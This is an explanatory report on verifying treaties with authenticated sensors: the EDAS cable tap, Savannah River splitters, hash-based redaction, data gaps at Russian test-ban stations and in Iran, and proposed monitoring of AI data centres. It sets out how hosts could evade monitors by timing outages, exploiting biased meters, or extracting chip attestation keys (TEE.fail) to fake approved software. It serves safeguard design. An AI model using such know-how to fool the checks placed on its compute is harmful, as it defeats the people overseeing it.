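An operator who sees a low reading before making its declaration can hide a removal by declaring the same low figure, as in the earlier 98-kilogram example. A reading that is too high can also help the operator. Suppose an item weighs 100.0 kg and the operator secretly removes 0.4 kg, but the IAEA's meter reads 0.4 kg too high and shows 100.0 kg. An operator who sees this reading knows that the error has hidden the removal and that it can safely declare 100.0 kg.

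An operator who can't see the meter's reading has to declare a weight before knowing whether the two will match. A false declaration might go unnoticed once, but repeating it is risky. If the meter's error is equally likely to be +0.4, 0 or −0.4 kg, and the operator takes 0.4 kg from each of 30 items that weighed 100.0 kg but still declares 100.0 kg for each, the readings will on average total 12 kg less than the declarations. Measurement errors alone would rarely add up to more than 4 kg, so the inspectors would have good reason to investigate.

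If the operator could see every reading first, it could make each declaration match. The inspectors would then have to discover the missing 12 kg from other records, such as how much material the plant had received.

The calculation works because random errors tend to cancel out, but a constant error does not. If the meter always reads 0.4 kg too high, an operator who knows this can take 0.4 kg from every item without seeing any of the new readings, and the figures will still agree. Delaying the readings doesn't fully prevent this, because an operator who eventually receives them can compare them with its own scale and work out the meter's usual error. The agency therefore has to recalibrate the meter, and may have reason to withhold some readings permanently.

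At Rokkasho, neither the operator nor the state was normally supposed to receive the IAEA's readings before the operator had made its declaration. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that the operator's accounting system therefore had to be fast, since a slow declaration delays everything that depends on it. Delayed access can be automatic, for example if the agency releases an old encryption key after receiving the declaration, as with Sandia's later electronic seals.

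The operator can't wait for readings it needs to run the plant. A technician filling a tank, for example, has to know how full it is. Poland, Drayer and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Joint Use Safeguards Applications* that the parties must agree on additional measures where they can't withhold the data. This applies to the operator's sensors on the 80 tanks at Rokkasho. The independent gauges on the 12 key tanks are valuable partly because the operator doesn't share them.

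### EDAS, a tap on the operator's cable

If the operator needs the readings immediately, the monitor can at least make sure that the monitor's own copy matches them. One method is branching, which copies the data on an operator's signal line without affecting the original. Some proposals for monitoring AI data centres would do much the same with network cables. Sandia developed a branching device for nuclear plants, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), with the European Commission, whose Euratom inspectors check civilian nuclear material in the European Union.

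*Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, sets out what inspectors and the facility operator each wanted. Inspectors wanted an exact and complete copy of the data, proof that it came from the agreed point on the cable, and protection against eavesdroppers. They also had to be able to interpret it, since an exact copy of "on" and "off" would be worthless if the operator had secretly agreed with its staff to reverse their meanings.

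The operator mainly required that the device never interfere with the plant, even if it failed. Inspectors must not be able to send anything back to the sensor. The operator also wanted to be able to physically bypass the device at any time, for any reason.

*Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes the version that met these requirements. It is a plastic box, 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres, that technicians insert in the cable close to the sensor. The operator's signal passes through the box on an unbroken conductor. If the box loses power, the operator's system continues to work.

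Inside the box, a small side circuit reads the voltages on the cable. Thomas and colleagues called this capacitive sensing, although the circuit has several stages. A resistor first limits the current the side circuit can draw. A receiver then turns the voltages into ones and zeros, which pass through an isolator. The isolator lets changing voltages cross a thin insulating layer without a direct electrical connection between the two sides. Data can cross only from the operator's side to the inspector's. The power supply for the operator's side has its own isolator, so that a power surge can't bypass the first isolator.

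EDAS copies traffic in both directions along the cable, so inspectors can see commands sent to the sensor as well as its replies. For example, if the operator sent a command to reset a scale's zero point, the copy would include that command.

A small processor then groups the copied data into packets. It doesn't interpret the data, so technicians have to set either a minimum or a maximum packet size to suit each instrument, and a time after which the processor sends whatever it has. A barcode scanner sends a short burst, which inspectors would like to receive as one packet. A laser rangefinder may send data continuously, and the processor has to cut this stream into blocks. If the technicians choose these settings badly, the inspector's computer can still reassemble the original stream.

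The processor adds the time to each packet, signs it with ECDSA, encrypts it and sends it to the inspector's computer. Between packets it sends signed "heartbeat" messages to show that it is still working. An eavesdropper can't read the encrypted messages but can tell whether the device is operating.

The prototype had two weaknesses that a dishonest operator could have exploited. The first came from the operator's right to bypass the box. Staff could unplug both ends of the cable from EDAS and join them together, and the prototype could not detect this. The heartbeats would continue, so an inspector might think that nobody had used the scale that day.

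The other weakness was in how the box and the inspector's computer exchanged keys. The box generated its own key pair and sent the computer the public key each time it connected. As with Sandia's early electronic seals, an operator who controlled the network could replace the public key with its own and sign invented data. The box and the computer also agreed on an encryption key over the same connection. Unless they had some other way to confirm each other's identity, the operator could have put its own computer between them and agreed on a separate key with each.

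### Nine months at Springfields

Euratom and Sandia tested EDAS at Springfields, a Westinghouse plant in the United Kingdom that makes nuclear fuel. The trial ran from March to November 2015, nearly nine years after they drafted their first plan for the project (Thomas, 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*). Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, enter and leave the plant through a portal where staff scan each cylinder's barcode and weigh it. The team put one EDAS box on the scanner's cable and another on the scale's.

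The boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weight events. In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Hymel and colleagues compared these with the operator's records and found that the boxes had copied all the data correctly. Inspectors could follow activity at the portal better by combining the barcode and weight streams than by using either alone. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

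The trial is good evidence that EDAS copies data accurately. With no errors in 1,361 events, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.2%, if the events were independent. The trial gives much less information about security, because the operator was cooperating and the comparison used the operator's own records. If the operator had rigged the scale, EDAS would have copied the false weights accurately, and they would have matched those records.

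*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists weaknesses the team found in the EDAS box. Its clock reset whenever it lost power, so later time stamps could be wrong. The box couldn't detect a disconnected cable or data on wires that the instrument didn't normally use. An operator could have sent the real readings along one of these unused wires and false ones along the wire that EDAS was copying. The box also needed a better cryptographic scheme and a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its keys.

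Sandia's next version addressed each of these problems:

| Weakness in the trial version | Change in the next version |
|---|---|
| The clock reset after a power cut | A battery-backed clock, accurate to five parts per million |
| The box didn't notice a disconnected cable | A signed warning when the cable is disconnected |
| The operator could send data on unused wires | A warning when there is activity on those wires |
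| An attacker could interfere with the key exchange | A key exchange that confirms identities |
| Nothing protected the private key from someone opening the box | Tamper sensors that erase the key in about 50 microseconds |

A clock that accurate would drift by less than three minutes a year. In a batch of ten, each box would cost about $370 for parts and enclosure, compared with about $270 for the trial version. The hardware should be a small part of the total cost, since the IAEA would still have to assess, install and inspect the system. At the end of 2016, Sandia was still testing the new version and talking to companies that might manufacture it.

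A stronger box wouldn't solve the timing problem, because the operator sees the readings at the same time as the inspectors. Thomas was clear that EDAS should supplement independent instruments, not replace them. He thought it could help inspectors understand an unexpected reading from their own equipment, or follow activity in an old plant with no room for a second scale.

Finch and colleagues suggested another use, at plants that seal spent fuel in canisters for permanent burial. Cranes there weigh each fuel assembly as they lift it, and vehicles record where each canister goes. Inspectors could use copies of these data to follow the fuel from its last measurement until burial, after which nobody can check it again. The weights and routes are unlikely to be secret, so an operator would have less reason to object to sharing them.

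### Savannah River's splitter and one-way interface

EDAS copies digital messages, but some detectors, such as the neutron coincidence counters that measure plutonium and similar material, produce only electrical pulses. A nucleus that splits releases several neutrons at almost the same time, so the electronics identify pulses that arrive close together. The detectors are large, heavy and expensive, and the IAEA often shares them with operators. Each side analyses the pulses with its own electronics.

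*Data Splitter for Joint Use with Oversight Agencies*, by DeRoller, Poland and Chapman, describes the usual procedure, in which the operator measures an item, moves the cables to the IAEA's electronics and measures it again. Repeatedly connecting the cables wears them out, and the IAEA has to trust the operator to measure the same item both times.

A simple T-shaped connector would send the pulses to both the operator and the IAEA, but it would also connect their cables electrically. The operator could attach a circuit to its own cable that cancelled some of the pulses in both cables, making the item seem to contain less material than it did. Cables of different lengths can cause errors even without tampering, because pulses reflect from the ends and the electronics may count them again.

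A team from Savannah River National Laboratory, working with Oak Ridge, built a splitter that gives the operator and the inspectors separate copies of a sensor's signal. Each incoming pulse goes through two separate optical isolators, which pass the signal on as light. Amplifiers then produce a fresh pulse for each side. Anything the operator does to its output should not affect the inspectors' copy.

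The team tried to defeat its own splitter with a circuit that fired opposing pulses in time with the real ones, but couldn't remove any counts from the IAEA's output. An operator could also try switching the power off for an instant as each pulse arrived. The splitter stores enough energy to cover such brief interruptions, but not a longer power cut.

The remaining weaknesses are in the cables. The demonstration version protected neither the cable from the detector to the splitter nor the one from the splitter to the IAEA's electronics. If an operator cancelled pulses before they reached the splitter, both sides would receive the same false count, and the match would make that count more convincing. The splitter doesn't sign its output, so the IAEA would need protected cable all the way to its own electronics.

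Savannah River also developed the Authenticated Sensor Interface Device, which sits between a sensor and the parties that use its data. A controller collects the readings, signs them, and sends them to a separate output module for each party. According to Poland and DeRoller's *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Securing Sensors and Data Transmission*, the controller connects to each module through a "data diode", a link that carries data in only one direction. The IAEA and the operator therefore can't use their connections to reach each other's networks, and the IAEA can't use its connection to reach the sensor.

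Each output module keeps a copy of the data it has sent. If the network fails, the IAEA can later retrieve the missing readings from its module without sending a command through the data diode. The controller also keeps the raw readings on a memory card, which an inspector can collect in person.

The choice between the Savannah River device and EDAS depends partly on how much equipment the operator will accept in its signal path. EDAS leaves the operator's wire intact, whereas the Savannah River device passes the operator's data through its own electronics and so needs a backup battery and a bypass in case it malfunctions. But it can work with many kinds of sensor, including analogue ones, and can poll sensors that transmit only on request. It might also let the IAEA delay the operator's copy until after the declaration, which EDAS can't do, although a plant would accept this only for data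 it didn't need immediately.

The evidence for the Savannah River device is thinner. By 2013 Poland and colleagues had bench-tested a prototype and expected to try it with a scale at a production plant that year. The later paper by Poland and DeRoller described the prototype and plans for more modules but gave no results from a plant. Both papers noted that the sensor and its cable should ideally be inside a tamper-indicating enclosure too, since a one-way link doesn't prevent someone from replacing the scale.

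### When the host reads the data first

IAEA inspectors try to see readings before the operator does. When nuclear warheads are involved, the host sees the data first, because it won't release a photograph or a radiation reading until its own staff have checked it for secrets. The monitor then has to accept data that the host has already handled, possibly with parts missing.

*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device called the Red Box for this situation. It collects data from sensors around the site and uses both secret-key and public-key cryptography. The box first checks that the data came from genuine monitoring equipment, then signs it and sends it to the host. The host reviews the data, removes anything sensitive and passes the rest to the monitor.

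The host can't change a signed reading unnoticed, but deleting even one character from a signed file to remove a secret also makes the signature invalid. The device therefore has to sign the data in a way that lets the monitor check the remaining parts separately.

*The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a later device that solves this with hashes. Suppose an inspection photograph consists of four pieces. The device calculates a hash of each piece and combines the four hashes into a single "root" hash. Both sides record the root hash before the host takes the photograph away for review.

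If the host decides that the third piece shows something secret, it gives the monitor the other three pieces and only the hash of the third. The monitor hashes the three pieces and combines those hashes with the one from the host. If the result matches the recorded root hash, the three visible pieces are unchanged. To alter one of them undetected, the host would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

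The hardware is simple and costs around $100. Hashing doesn't require a secret key, so neither side has to accept a sealed device containing the other's secret, and the hardware is easier to inspect than a signing device. However, the two sides have to agree on the root hash when it is computed, because a host that could replace the hash before the monitor recorded it could also replace the photograph.

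A hash can also reveal a short piece of data that the host meant to hide. If the missing piece is a weight between 0 and 1,000 kg, recorded to the nearest 0.1 kg, there are only about 10,000 possible values. The monitor could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched. The device can prevent this by attaching a long random number to each piece before hashing it, as long as the host withholds the random numbers for the pieces it removes. The random numbers the host releases could carry hidden messages, like those in Simmons's signatures, so the host would want to know how the device generates them.

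The monitor cannot determine from either device whether the host had a good reason to remove something. A host could cover the one part of a photograph that shows a broken seal, and the rest would still pass the check. The parties need to agree beforehand on what the host may remove and what the monitor can do if it thinks the host has removed too much.

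## Missing and withheld data

A host state can hand over a photograph with part of it covered, or it can supply no image at all by cutting the camera's power, keeping the recording or taking the camera down. None of this involves forging a reading, so a signature can't prevent it.

### What a gap reveals

Suppose the detector beside the doorway sends message 1041 and the next one to arrive is 1057. The monitor can tell from the counter in the signed messages that 15 are missing. Heartbeat messages like those from the EDAS box show when the gap occurred. If the detector sends one a minute, and 1041 left at 02:14 and 1057 at 02:30, the gap began within a minute of 02:14.

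The counter also helps show where the problem was. If it jumps to 1057, the detector was still producing messages and something beyond it lost them. If it resumes at 1042 after 15 minutes, the detector itself had stopped, probably because it had no power. Both can happen by accident, but a host can also cause either by pulling out a plug.

If the detector kept copies, the monitor can ask for the 15 messages again, and valid signatures will show that nobody changed them. When Herrington and colleagues rehearsed the certification of US test ban stations, they checked the requirement that a station store its data during a communications failure and send them afterwards. Data can be recovered this way only if the sensor kept running, because a detector without power does not record the neutrons that pass it.

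A backup battery lets the device record when outside power failed. If the whole town lost power in the same minute, a fault is more likely, although a government can also cut a town's power. The records can narrow down what happened, but they can't show whether it was deliberate.

### How much silence 98% allows

The test ban network must deliver 95% to 98% of its data, depending on the type of station, according to CTBTO (2015). The requirement for the communications network that carries the data is 99.5%.

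A station that must deliver 98% of its data each year can be silent for 7.3 days. At 95%, the allowance is just over 18 days. A worker can wheel a canister past a detector in a minute. An hour without seismic data could include the local signal from an underground explosion, and a radioactive cloud might pass a station in a day or two. A host that chose when the gaps occurred could keep any of these events out of the station's data and still meet the annual target. A missing week matters less for a violation that takes months, such as making parts for thousands of centrifuges.

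An annual availability percentage is a useful measure when outages are random. A station that operates 98% of the time then has a 98% chance of recording any particular explosion. A cheating host would time outages to coincide with its explosions, so the percentage would not give the chance of recording them.

Limiting the length of each gap helps, but no affordable equipment can be guaranteed never to lose a minute of data. A second sensor with its own power supply and cable is more useful. If each sensor fails to report 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be out together only about three and a half hours a year. The host could still interrupt both, but a joint failure would then be rare enough to justify sending somebody to look.

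Stations often miss the 98% target. Sid Ahmed's *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System Stations* reports that about 73% of the primary seismic stations met it, a share that had barely changed since 2013. Infrasound stations, which detect very low-pitched sound in the air, did better, with more than 90% meeting it in 2022. The analysis drew on roughly 1,000 problem reports a year.

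Many causes of missing data are mundane, such as the power cuts and cable-eating rodents mentioned on CTBTO's *International Data Centre* page. But Sid Ahmed also had a "host country" category for non-technical problems, which often needed long discussions before anyone could fix them. These problems were few but caused heavy data losses at the primary seismic stations.

According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), slow customs clearance for spare parts lengthened repairs and reduced the data available. Of the 89 states with stations or laboratories in the network, only 49 had signed an agreement covering matters such as tax exemption and site work, and 41 of those agreements were in force. The lack of an agreement sometimes caused major delays. A host that wanted to keep a station out of service could hold the replacement part in customs, and to the CTBTO this would look like an ordinary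 administrative delay.

### The Russian stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least seven people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. According to the Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation*, the US State Department concluded that the Russians had been recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed after a failed test.

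Russia had seven stations in the test ban network that sampled the air for radioactive particles. Its defence ministry ran them and had also conducted the missile test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). By 13 August only two of the seven were sending data to Vienna, as Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reported. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, named the other five:

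| Station | Stopped sending | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | Still silent in autumn 2019 |
| Kirov | 10 August | Still silent in autumn 2019 |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | Between late August and autumn |
| Bilibino | 13 August | By 20 August |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | By 20 August |

Russian officials first told CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said instead that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. The treaty was not in force, and a CTBTO spokesperson confirmed that sharing data was not yet binding (Finnegan, 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he didn't know who the stations reported to.

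The CTBTO avoided accusing anyone. Its head, Lassina Zerbo, had spoken of "technical problems" and published a map of where the cloud might have gone. On 20 August he announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling data", as TASS reported, and praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. According to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuels Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast*, the CTBTO did not comment that day on the stations that were still not sending data. There appears to be no public record that Dubna and Kirov ever delivered their missing samples.

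Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated the odds that five stations would independently fall silent within days of each other. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) summarised his finding that this was extraordinarily unlikely. As a rough illustration, if each station were independently silent on 5% of days, five particular stations would all be silent on the same day about once in 3.2 million days.

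This rules out five separate faults but not a shared one, which is possible because the same ministry ran every station. The geography is better evidence of withholding. Dubna and Kirov stopped on the day the simulated cloud began to reach them, according to a Reuters story in The Fiji Times, and the stations further east followed. The two that kept transmitting, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the cloud's path. A shared fault that silenced five of the seven stations at random would have had a 1 in 21 chance of sparing those two. Both are on the Pacific side of the country and might have shared a working link, so this isn't proof, but deliberate withholding seems by far the most likely explanation.

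Russia had already admitted the accident, so it had little to gain by hiding the explosion. It had more reason to hide the mixture of isotopes in the air, which could have helped other governments work out the engine's design. Russia's weather service later reported four isotopes that confirmed nuclear fission, but Pollack thought they revealed little else. Jeffrey Lewis, also at Middlebury, considered the silence pointless because the network is too dense for one country to hide an event. He was right about the event itself, but withholding data can still hide some details, because short-lived isotopes decay before the air reaches a foreign station.

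The long outages at Dubna and Kirov made Russia look guilty, but it could probably have been more discreet. In the simulation, the cloud reached both stations on 10 and 11 August. If it had cleared them within a few days, Russia could have withheld only those days' data and stayed within the 7.3 missing days a year that a 98% requirement allows.

### Iran's recordings, 2021 to 2026

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers let the IAEA monitor more in Iran than its ordinary safeguards agreement did. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out these extra commitments. Under an arrangement that began on 21 February, the agency's cameras and other instruments kept running, but their recordings stayed in Iran (IAEA, 2022). The storage media were to be kept under both the agency's seal and Iran's (IAEA, 2021). The agency hoped to get the recordings eventually and re-establish its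 "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what had happened.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* quotes the IAEA's warning that its equipment in Iran could not be left for more than three months without servicing. That limit passed on 24 August 2021, while Iran was not answering requests for access.

By then the record already had a gap. In June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the agency's four cameras. When inspectors saw them on 4 September, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two seemed intact, according to Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remains.

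Iran's envoy argued that a servicing agreement reached that month did not cover Karaj because the site was still under security and judicial investigation, EA WorldView reported. In December Iran agreed to let the IAEA put cameras back. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he doubted that the footage was really missing, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder. The agency had no way to settle the question, since an explosion can destroy a memory card, but a host can also remove one and blame the explosion.

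The camera had stored its recordings at the workshop, so one incident could damage both the camera and the only copy. Sending encrypted pictures to a second site under joint seals would have saved everything recorded up to the blast, and the agency still would not have had access to the pictures until Iran agreed to release them.

In January 2022 inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj, and Iran moved the work to Esfahan, where the agency installed new cameras, according to another IAEA report (2022). Between 9 and 11 June, at Iran's request, the agency removed all the equipment it had installed under the nuclear deal, so even the recording stopped. The equipment included 27 cameras, a flow monitor at a heavy water plant and the enrichment monitor at Natanz, which had let inspectors follow the work there remotely (Los Angeles Times, *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites,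 U.N. says*, 2022).

In June 2022 the IAEA (2022) reported that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge about Iran's production since 23 February 2021 of rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of a centrifuge. If Iran returned to the deal and released the surviving recordings, the agency could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with them. That check would establish less than full continuity of knowledge, because a declaration could match every surviving recording and still omit rotors made while no camera was running. Rotors are small enough to store almost anywhere, and inspectors can't count them afterwards the way they can remeasure a known stock of uranium.

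The present gap is much larger. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Nuclear sites were also hit in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA said in a confidential report on 13 November that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never visited.

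Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Others bombed Iran's plants, but Iran decided to keep inspectors out of them. A treaty that deals with lost data needs separate provisions for damage to a site and a host state's refusal to allow access.

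### Rules for responding to a gap

The mildest rule is a repair deadline, which limits each outage as well as the yearly total and doesn't require anyone to accuse the host. Civilian computing contracts already combine the two limits. One service agreement at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, requires 99% annual availability for accepting data while the accelerator is running and a response to any interruption within 12 hours, with longer deadlines at less important times. A treaty could similarly set a short deadline for days when a vault is open and a longer one for when it is sealed.

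An honest host may miss a deadline because of a storm, a supplier or the monitor's own slow technicians. Keeping spare parts at the site under joint seals would prevent delays in getting parts and stop the host from using such delays as an excuse. Time that a part spends in the host's customs should count against the host, because otherwise the host could extend its own deadline by holding the part. Even a 12-hour deadline would not stop the host from removing a canister in the first minute of an outage.

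**Automatic inspection after a gap** deals with that case better. If inspectors find every canister still there, the cause of the gap hardly matters, as with a broken seal. Because the visit is automatic, the monitor doesn't have to persuade a political body that the host is cheating. Inspections under the test ban treaty will not be automatic even when it enters into force, since a member state has to request them.

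Visiting after every gap could become a heavy burden. If 100 sensors each have ten short gaps a year, the host would have to receive inspectors 1,000 times. The monitor could instead visit after every long gap and a random tenth of the short ones. A host that needed ten short gaps to move its material would then face a 65% chance of at least one visit. To detect the move, inspectors would have to arrive before the host could reverse it.

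The host also has reason to fear that a monitor will use a faulty sensor as a pretext to enter the building. The agreement should limit any resulting inspection to what the sensor covered, and the monitor should pay if its own equipment caused the failure. Inspection is much less useful when the evidence has gone, as it had after the cloud passed Dubna, or when the missing objects could be anywhere, as with Iran's rotors.

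The harshest rule would treat unexplained data loss as non-compliance. The argument for it is that the host controls the site and most of the evidence about the failure. If the monitor has to prove intent, a careful host can always blame the network. Requiring the host to explain the loss removes much of the benefit of withholding data.

In 2020 the United States accused China of blocking data from its test ban stations. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reported a different explanation from the CTBTO, which said that transmission stopped in 2018 after the stations had completed certification and resumed in August 2019 once the CTBTO and China had agreed on contracts for running them. A later US report did not repeat the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. A strict rule on missing data would have treated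 this contract negotiation as a treaty violation. By Sid Ahmed's figures, a rule that penalised every station below 98% would catch about a quarter of the primary seismic stations, though nearly all of them presumably fell short for innocent reasons.

A fairer rule would judge the host by what it does after a gap in the data. The host would have to hand over the device's stored data, let technicians repair it and admit inspectors to the area it covered, all by fixed dates. Refusing any of these without a reason the treaty allows would count as non-compliance, whatever caused the original failure. An honest host whose cable had failed by accident could meet these demands with some inconvenience, but a host that had used the outage to move something would have to risk discovery or refuse openly.

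This would have pressured Russia to produce the samples from Dubna and Kirov if the obligation to send data had been binding. War is harder to provide for because a host can't safely admit inspectors to a site under attack. The treaty would have to suspend the deadlines during the fighting and specify who decides when they resume. The monitor would also need to take a new inventory before relying on its sensors again.

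## Authenticating sensors in AI data centres

Researchers have proposed putting similar equipment in data centres to verify treaties that would limit artificial intelligence. Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Using the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference. A treaty might ban training runs above a certain size but allow inference, so the monitor would need to know what the chips in a foreign building were doing.

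*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six ways to check compliance with such agreements. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three depend on equipment in the host's building: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors for quantities such as power and temperature. Cameras would help show that nobody had moved or altered the chips. All of this remains a proposal, and Baker and colleagues expected that hosts could get around the technical methods until research had progressed substantially.

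The monitor could take its readings from the AI chips or from separate devices. In either case, it has to know that the readings are authentic.

### Chips that sign statements about themselves

Many server processors contain a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including software that the machine's owner controls. The environment can also sign an attestation, which is a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

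A treaty could use attestation to check what software a chip has loaded. The monitor sends the chip a fresh random number, so that an old signed statement can't be reused. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash and the random number with its attestation key. The monitor checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the hash with that of the software both sides approved. If the approved software logs every job, the monitor gets a much more direct view of the work than any outside sensor could give.

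All of this depends on the attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). With these keys, the researchers could run AI work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

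A host that did the same could run any software it liked while a separate program signed statements about the approved software. The monitor would receive valid signatures, correct hashes and the right random numbers.

Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protections. AMD took a similar position, and SC Media reported at the time that neither company intended to issue mitigations. This position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the provider's guards keep strangers away from the servers, but under a treaty the guards work for the host, which can open a server whenever it likes.

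Later processors may resist this attack, but the chips already installed would remain vulnerable. Baker and colleagues noted that hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. They estimated, for example, that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also cited Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type, so treaty designers should expect more.

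Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even a state would find it impractical to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one in a specialised laboratory. The argument is good for attacks that need such a laboratory, but weaker for those that use cheap, off-the-shelf electronics, especially if the host has months to carry them out.

Sealing the servers and monitoring them with cameras could keep the host's technicians away from the memory. The monitor would then depend on seals and cameras to protect the key, as it does at a seismic station, and attestation would no longer remove the need to guard the equipment.

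Trust in the chip also depends on who made it. Ansari describes how Nvidia's H100 relies on keys fused into the chip during manufacture. If China were monitoring an American data centre, it would have to trust that an American company had kept no copies of the keys and would not certify a false chip for its government. If an American monitor relied on the same chips in a Chinese data centre, the Chinese host might fear a hidden function that served the monitor.

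Ansari thought states were more likely to pose a serious threat by introducing a backdoor during design or manufacture than by attacking individual chips, because a backdoor could affect a whole production run. Random selection gives little protection against a backdoor that every copy shares. Baker and colleagues suggested removing a chip's layers one at a time, scanning each with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the design. The examiners would also need to establish that the design itself was sound, and a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

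### Devices outside the chips

A separate device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers don't have to sacrifice security for speed. Technicians can also add it to existing servers. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues expected separate devices to avoid the worst hardware security problems, though not all of them.

The safeguards Baker and colleagues propose for the host begin with a simple, open design that both sides vet and use, and perhaps develop together. The host scans the devices, dismantles a random sample and oversees their manufacture. It also physically limits what they can send, often by keeping them off the internet. The monitor wants the devices to come from a supply chain it trusts. It also vets them and relies on tamper-evident enclosures. Its inspectors routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures. Baker and colleagues would ideally add tamper-proofing,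 which is much harder to achieve.

These measures closely resemble the ones proposed for warhead inspections, and they leave the same dispute over who handles the equipment last.

The large number of devices helps the monitor, though. A host may need to rig only one instrument to hide a warhead, but it would have to rig many to hide a breach of the rules that Baker and colleagues had in mind, which concern thousands of AI chips working for months. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks with 32 chips each and one sensor per rack, and the host alters 50 sensors to hide the work of 1,600 chips. Inspectors who open 50 enclosures at random have about a 93% chance of picking at least one altered sensor. If the host alters only five, the chance falls to about 23%, but the host can then hide the work of only 160 chips. These figures assume that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it.

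Network taps produce far more data than power sensors. According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, and links between individual chips can carry terabytes. A tap on a server link would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so taps would have to record random samples or analyse the data as it passed. If the host could predict the sampling, it could send prohibited data between samples.

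Tapping the fastest links would mean redesigning hardware that manufacturers keep secret or package together with the chip. Some of the traffic may also be encrypted, in which case the monitor's equipment needs the key. Even an authentic copy of the traffic has to be interpreted, and according to Baker and colleagues, confirming from such data that a group of chips ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

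*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposed tapping only the cables that connect a cluster of chips to the outside world. Passive optical splitters would copy the light in each fibre, much as branching copies the signal from a plant operator's scale. The monitor would record hashes of everything that went in or out. An auditor could later pick some hashes and require the host to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. As with the Hash Box, the host couldn't substitute other data unnoticed.

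Hashes don't reveal messages hidden in the timing of the signals or in the routine information attached to each packet, so a gateway would remove these variations before the data left. Where the gateway needed random numbers, the two sides would generate them together so neither could choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues designed the system to work without any processor that both sides must trust. They estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with fairly cheap parts.

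The aim is to stop a host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work through the tapped cables. The taps don't prevent the work itself, and someone could still carry the results out on a storage drive. The monitor would also have to search the building for untapped cables.

### A current probe on one chip

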